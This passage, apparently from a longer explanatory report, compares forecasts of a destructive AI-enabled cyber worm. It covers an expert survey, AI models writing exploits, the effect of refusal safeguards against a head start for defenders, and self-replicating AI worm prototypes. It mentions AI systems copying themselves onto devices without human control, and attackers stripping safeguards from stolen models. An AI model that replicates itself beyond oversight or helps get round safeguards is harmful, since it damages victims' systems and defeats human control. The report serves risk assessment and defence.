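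The formula also works badly for a class in which only some people are capable. If a quarter of professionals can do it, the formula uses a one-in-four chance that all of them can, when in fact thousands of people would be able to do it. An 85 percent chance that someone is willing corresponds to about two willing people on average. If each has a one-in-four chance of being capable, the chance that at least one is both willing and capable is 38 percent, not the 21 percent the formula gives.

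Other simplifications push the estimate up. The formula treats willingness and capability as unrelated, although skilled people usually have better jobs and more to lose. It also treats the classes as independent, but one leak or one new AI model could enable several of them in the same year. Attacks would then cluster, and more years would pass without any. The formula leaves out accidental releases.

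### Forecasts made before Claude Mythos

The survey ended in January 2026, three months before Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. It also wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch.

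None of the exploits that Anthropic described fully meets the definition of an elite exploit. The closest gave full control of machines running the FreeBSD operating system without any action by the victim, but far fewer than ten million systems use FreeBSD. These results also came from expert teams with large computing budgets, while the survey scenario concerns moderately skilled individuals working alone.

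The median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029, though Halstead and Righetti give 2032 and 2030 elsewhere in the same study. They now call these forecasts conservative, and find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as strong as Mythos, without safeguards, would already reach that level. They also cite an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six months, so such a model would arrive around October 2026. The AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cybersecurity agency described in November still relied on known weaknesses, so there is no sign yet that ordinary criminals have elite exploits.

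### Safeguards and a head start for defenders

Halstead and Righetti also asked how two policies would change the risk, compared with releasing the same AI model openly. Under the first, companies keep the model on their own servers, train it to refuse requests for exploits and patch ways around the refusals. Under the second, four large software companies and three groups of vetted security testers get an unrestricted version four months before the model's weights are released to everyone.

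The median expert and the median forecaster thought both policies would reduce the chance of a $10 billion worm. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect. Those who doubted the safeguards pointed out that companies struggle to tell an attacker from a legitimate researcher. They also worried that a skilled group could steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits to others.

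The safeguards scenario assumes that open-weight models stay no better than the best ones of August 2024. Those models have since improved far beyond that, so the estimate probably overstates what one company's refusals can achieve now. Halstead and Righetti suggest that developers should judge misuse over 6 to 12 months, because attackers can later switch to an open-weight model, in which case safeguards mostly delay misuse.

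Four months could be enough to patch software that updates itself. Halstead and Righetti think users install 90 percent of patches for widely used software within two weeks to three months, which leaves defenders at least a month to find and repair the flaws. Several respondents were less hopeful, because defenders have to protect everything and may have too many flaws to fix at once. Openly releasing the model afterwards would also let attackers keep searching for flaws that defenders had missed.

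### What carries over to AI worms

The prototype that Guan and colleagues built didn't need a sophisticated exploit. Giving software companies early access would do little to stop it, because software patches don't fix reused passwords.

The near-zero capability figures for individuals don't apply to such a worm either, because they reflect the cost of an elite exploit. Nobody has measured the chance that hobbyists could build a destructive AI worm. With Halstead and Righetti's figures for every other class of attacker, a 5 percent chance would raise the total yearly probability from 4 to 9 percent, and a 20 percent chance would raise it to 23 percent.

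The willingness figures apply only to worms meant to destroy data. Halstead and Righetti left out worms that build botnets, and their definition would also exclude a criminal's worm that mines cryptocurrency. Criminals have repeatedly released both kinds, so their willingness to release a quiet AI worm is probably well above 4 percent.

### Other forecasts

Forecasts specifically about AI worms are higher, but they mostly concern much smaller events. *AI Warning Signs*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, asked whether an AI system would copy itself onto at least 50 devices before 2030 without continued human control. A January 2025 copy of the page showed 82 percent, or about 29 percent a year over five years. The market was small, and the estimate predates every experiment with AI worms that could break into machines.

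On an online forum, one commenter who had read about the Toronto experiment gave a 20 percent chance that such worms would appear by the end of 2026 and an 80 percent chance that they would be seen outside the laboratory by the end of 2027. If none appears before 2027, those numbers imply a 75 percent chance that one will during that year. This one person's guess deserves very little weight. The commenter had misremembered the experiment as lacking full self-replication, and admitted the mistake when another reader objected. The commenter also expected badly protected networks to suffer most, with losses not much greater than those from conventional attacks.

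| Forecast | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead and Righetti's medians | Data-destroying worm, no better AI | One year | 4% |
| Forecasters' medians | Same | One year | 26% |
| Experts' medians | Same | One year | 38% |
| Forecasters, asked directly | Worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | 2026 | About 5%, or 15% if AI helps write exploits |
| Experts, asked directly | Same | 2026 | About 12%, or 41% if AI helps write exploits |
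| *AI Warning Signs* | AI system copies itself onto 50 devices | Before 2030 | 82% |
| Forum commenter | AI worm outside the laboratory | By the end of 2027 | 80% |

The estimates differ mostly because they cover events of different sizes. A mining worm on 50 neglected servers would settle the Manifold question but would be about 13,000 times smaller than NotPetya. A hobbyist or a careless researcher could plausibly cause an event that small with a modest improvement on the Toronto prototype. A worm that caused $10 billion in damage would also have to spread between organisations faster than defenders could clean it up, and no experiment has shown an AI worm doing that.
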